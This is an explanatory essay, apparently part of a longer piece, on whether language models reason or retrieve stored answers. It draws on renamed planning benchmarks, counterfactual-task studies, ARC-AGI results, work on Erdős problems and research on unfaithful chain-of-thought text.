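Newer models do much better. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban (a game of pushing boxes) and delivery problems. They then replaced every name with a random string. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

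| System | Standard names (of 360) | Random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Renaming reduced the number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved by only 6 percent, though its working text grew longer. It was nearly level with a planner that had won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The planner needs only a single processor core, while the language models need large clusters of GPUs.

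These tasks were also much too large for a model to have memorized every answer. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, which gives about 251,000 pairs of start and goal. Only a few thousand of these puzzles differ in more than the labels on the blocks, so a model could have memorized them all. With 20 blocks, at least 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> puzzles differ in more than their labels, about 20 billion times the number of tokens in Llama 2's training text. PlanBench's 600 puzzles have at most five blocks, and Corrêa and colleagues used up to 477.

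Gemini 3.1 Pro's working text showed that it often recognized a familiar puzzle behind the random strings, such as pushing boxes around a grid. It did so consistently in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. Renaming lowered its total by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it did not recognize. Small differences mean little here, since it solved four more delivery tasks with random strings than with the standard names.

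How researchers run and grade the test also affects the scores. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues tested two recent models without tools on Mystery Blocksworld, in three runs of 50 puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 percent and GPT-5.4 only 33 percent. Another language model graded the answers by comparing each with a reference plan, so it may have rejected correct plans that differed from the reference. GPT-5.4 also scored only 49 percent on delivery problems with ordinary names, so renaming was probably not its main difficulty. When GPT-5.4 only had to write the rules in a formal language and a conventional planner searched for the solution, the two together solved every renamed puzzle. GPT-5.4 could evidently read the renamed rules correctly, which GPT-4 could not do reliably even with a dictionary.

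### Odd conventions, rare answers and new numbers

Researchers had already run several other tests of this type on models of the GPT-4 generation. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues changed the conventions of eleven familiar tasks. One task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89. Others involved a version of the Python programming language that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. Wu and colleagues also asked simple control questions, such as which number comes next, to check that the model had understood the new convention.

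The models usually did better than chance under the new conventions, but consistently and substantially worse than under the normal ones. They were also better at adding in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in the rarely used bases 9 and 11. A rule for adding in any base would work equally well in all of them, so the models' skill must have depended partly on how much text in each base they had seen.

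McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, showed that a language model's accuracy depends on how likely the correct answer is as text, as well as on the task. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but 13 percent when it was an unlikely one, although decoding takes the same steps in both cases. Its answers drifted towards common text, much as AIFS's forecasts for 2049 drifted towards the climate of its training data.

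McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on o1-preview in 2024. Its accuracy was 92 percent for the most likely messages and 47 percent for the least likely. It did better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap remained. Kambhampati and colleagues cite this follow-up as evidence that reasoning models can be brittle when the prompt changes.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 grade-school word problems from a well-known test into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Scores varied between versions and were mostly lower than on the original questions, and changing the numbers lowered them more than changing the names. Small differences like these are weak evidence, because a model that is right 90 percent of the time on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way. The new numbers may also have made the arithmetic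 harder.

GSM-Symbolic tested language models on math word problems with an added sentence that has no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such sentences lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by about 17 for o1-preview. The models seem to have learned to use every number in a word problem. That rule works well for school textbooks, and a child who has done many such exercises might well make the same mistake.

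The planning tasks of Corrêa and colleagues are the closest later counterpart to these experiments. On unfamiliar versions of the tasks, GPT-4.1 lost all of its performance, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about a twentieth.

### What a lower score shows

People can know a rule and still apply it badly. Most adults could learn to add in base 9 in a few minutes, but they would be slower and make more mistakes than in base 10. Those mistakes would not show that they had only memorized sums. A model's drop in accuracy on a changed task is therefore stronger evidence of memorization if people's accuracy does not drop as well. IEEE Spectrum reports such a comparison by Martha Lewis of the University of Amsterdam, who gave people and language models standard tests of analogy and then new variants. Both did well on the standard tests, but on the variants the models' scores dropped far more than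 people's did, a difference that ordinary human mistakes do not explain.

The size of the drop in score also matters. If every Blocksworld plan had ten steps and a model got each step right with the same probability, o1-preview's 97.8 percent on ordinary puzzles would correspond to 99.8 percent per step, and its 52.8 percent on renamed puzzles to about 94 percent. That looks like a model that has the rules but occasionally slips on the confusing names. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 90 percent per step on ordinary puzzles and 53 percent on renamed ones, a drop too large for occasional slips to explain.

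The same issue came up in a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), an Apple paper that tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy was high for small stacks and collapsed beyond a certain size, which the paper interpreted as a basic limit of such models. But the shortest solution for n disks takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A solver that knew the method but made an average of one mistake per thousand moves would finish 7 disks 88 percent of the time, 10 disks 36 percent, and 12 disks less than 2 percent. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse.

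Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, blame the collapse on the experiment's design, including its ban on tools and the limits on how much text a model can write. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* objects more generally that individual failures cannot prove that a model never reasons. That is right, but the lookup claim is about how a model got a particular kind of answer. If a model solves a puzzle in familiar words and fails on the same puzzle in unfamiliar ones, its success must have depended partly on the familiar words.

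Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory got results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever they call it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Apple did not make its researchers available to respond.

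A good score on a changed task is also ambiguous. It rules out a lookup that depends on the exact words, but the system might have recognized the underlying structure, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with Sokoban, and then used a stored method. To rule that out too, researchers need tasks whose structure is new.

### Puzzles written to be new

François Chollet, who described prompts as queries to a store of programs, designed the ARC-AGI tests for this purpose in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. The organizers keep some puzzles private, so the answers to those should not be in any training text.

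This removes stored answers, but developers can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, which would give it a stock of likely rules to try. The best models now score close to 100 percent on the first version of the test.

A solver can also produce the right grid without finding the intended rule. If the rule is "remove the top object", but the top object is also the smallest in every example, a solver that removes the smallest object will pass whenever the same is true of the test grid. Melanie Mitchell and her co-workers at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models did well on a set of visual puzzles partly by using such surface-level shortcuts, according to Quanta Magazine.

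ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player must work out what each move does and what counts as winning. The foundation reports that people can solve all of the games. According to the April 2026 revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best model score at release was 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September.

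Astra got that score on the foundation's Standard *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The foundation uses this score to compare models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long session. The model's training was the same in both cases, so the 37-point gap must come from how well it could keep track of the current game, which has little to do with stored answers.

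The jump from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months is harder to interpret. At release, the models scored close to zero on games that people could solve, as expected if they relied on having seen similar games. By September, Astra could play most of them. Copying or blending earlier games is unlikely to explain this, since each private game has its own rules. But a model can learn a general way to explore an unfamiliar game, such as trying each move once and noting what changes, and developers could have taught this on the public games or similar ones. The method would still be stored from training, but a person who has played many video games also approaches a new one that way.

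### Unsolved problems in mathematics

If no mathematician has solved a problem, a model cannot retrieve the solution. According to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in a single attempt in May 2026. The problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Lists of unsolved problems are not always up to date. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that a website listed as open. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the site, explained that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had not known about. This was useful literature searching, but it was ordinary retrieval. Quanta Magazine also mentions work by Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao, who used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to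 67 problems. The improvements cannot be copies, but the rediscoveries are weak evidence about lookup because the earlier solutions may have been in the training text.

Single successes also don't show how often a model succeeds, because few developers announce their failures. Testing on a fixed list of problems avoids this. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős run, AI solved two of 68 problems within a fixed budget, though it might have solved more with a larger one. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not yet released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many problems the model attempted.

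A correct proof of an open problem rules out copying and blending whole solutions but not recombining, because a model can have a stored method without a stored answer. Mathematical papers contain thousands of techniques, and a new proof may apply a technique from one field to a problem in another. In Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often unstacked every block onto the table and then built the goal from scratch. Its training text could not have contained the plan for a new arrangement of several dozen blocks, but this method is well known and works for any arrangement. Similarly, Ruis and colleagues found that the influential passages for slope problems explained how to do the calculation but did not contain the answer.

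The boundary between retrieval and reasoning is less clear in research mathematics. Applying a known technique to a new problem requires noticing that it fits, adapting it, and checking that every step still holds. Most human proofs also use known techniques, so if we call this retrieval, most mathematicians retrieve too, and the word no longer distinguishes language models from people. If we call it reasoning, critics can fairly ask whether a model does it reliably or only when it happens to hit on the right combination. Two successes in 68 attempts would be consistent with either retrieval or reasoning.

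### Is a reasoning model still retrieving?

Kambhampati has adjusted his account of language models since reasoning models appeared. In his 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he said that training a model further on solved planning problems might improve its scores, but would only turn planning into a kind of memory-based retrieval. In 2024 he and his co-authors allowed that o1 might be an approximate reasoner.

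By 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues had described the training of reasoning models as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". For example, a model might at first multiply two four-digit numbers correctly once in twenty tries. A checking program picks out the correct tries, and training makes them more likely. Soon the model is right nearly every time and also gets some five-digit multiplications right, so training can continue at that size. If the model never succeeded at a given size, there would be nothing to reward and it could not improve. On this account, the checking program does the reasoning, and the model stores the results for longer and longer problems.

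They said in the same paper that the jury was "still out" on whether reasoning models had moved beyond approximate retrieval. In 2026 Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that he places these models between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He thinks most of them have probably not learned the algorithm for the tasks they solve. He compares the working text to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring back something useful. He said of the unit distance result, "We are in wondrous times," and does not deny that the models work.

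He bases this mainly on studies of the working text. His laboratory trained models to imitate the steps of a known search algorithm and found that many of the steps they wrote were invalid even when the final answer was right. In 2025 the laboratory found that replacing a model's correct working text with incorrect or irrelevant text did not lower its scores on a formal reasoning task. Quanta Magazine also describes a study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30 to 60 percent of the steps that open reasoning models wrote had little effect on their answers to math questions. In a 2024 New York University study, strings of dots could replace readable working text.

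These findings are good evidence that the working text is not a reliable record of how a model got its answer, but weaker evidence that the model retrieves the answer. The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds numbers by a trigonometric rule and writes no working. Claude 3.5 Haiku's written explanation of 36 + 59 gave the school method, though the model had used a different one. A model may calculate in its internal activity and write something unrelated, and dots could help by giving the network more steps in which to calculate. Kharlapenko and colleagues found direct evidence of such hidden work when the vectors they inserted improved QwQ-32B's answers.

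Bubeck says that the model reasons as a person would, and he points out that OpenAI has released the chain of thought for the unit distance proof. OpenAI actually released a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw working text of their reasoning models, so outsiders cannot check his claim on the most capable models.

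*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) offers a philosophical answer to the complaint that the working text is mere imitation. It accepts that these models do not understand anything in the demanding sense of having mental states, but argues that imitating the steps of reasoning well enough is a way of reasoning. This doesn't help settle whether the steps determine the answer, and the studies that Kambhampati relies on suggest that many of them do not.

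*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) tried to separate reasoning from retrieval by interfering with several models' reasoning and with their stored answers, to see which had more influence on the final answer. It found both processes in the same models. Models trained to imitate the output of another reasoning model relied more on stored answers, while larger models and those trained by reinforcement learning relied more on their reasoning. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning mainly stores answers in memory, though the experiments could only use models whose parameters are public.

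Problem length gives a more direct test of Kambhampati's account. If a model stores solutions from training, its accuracy should fall sharply just beyond the longest problems it trained on, by more than a steady error rate per step would predict. A model that has learned the algorithm should keep solving problems past that length, with errors growing only as fast as the number of steps. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 produced one correct plan of 1,729 steps, and several models produced correct plans of more than 200. These are far longer than the 16 steps of the longest PlanBench puzzles, but nobody outside the companies knows how long the problems in training were. Researchers who trained an open model themselves could set that length and measure accuracy beyond it.
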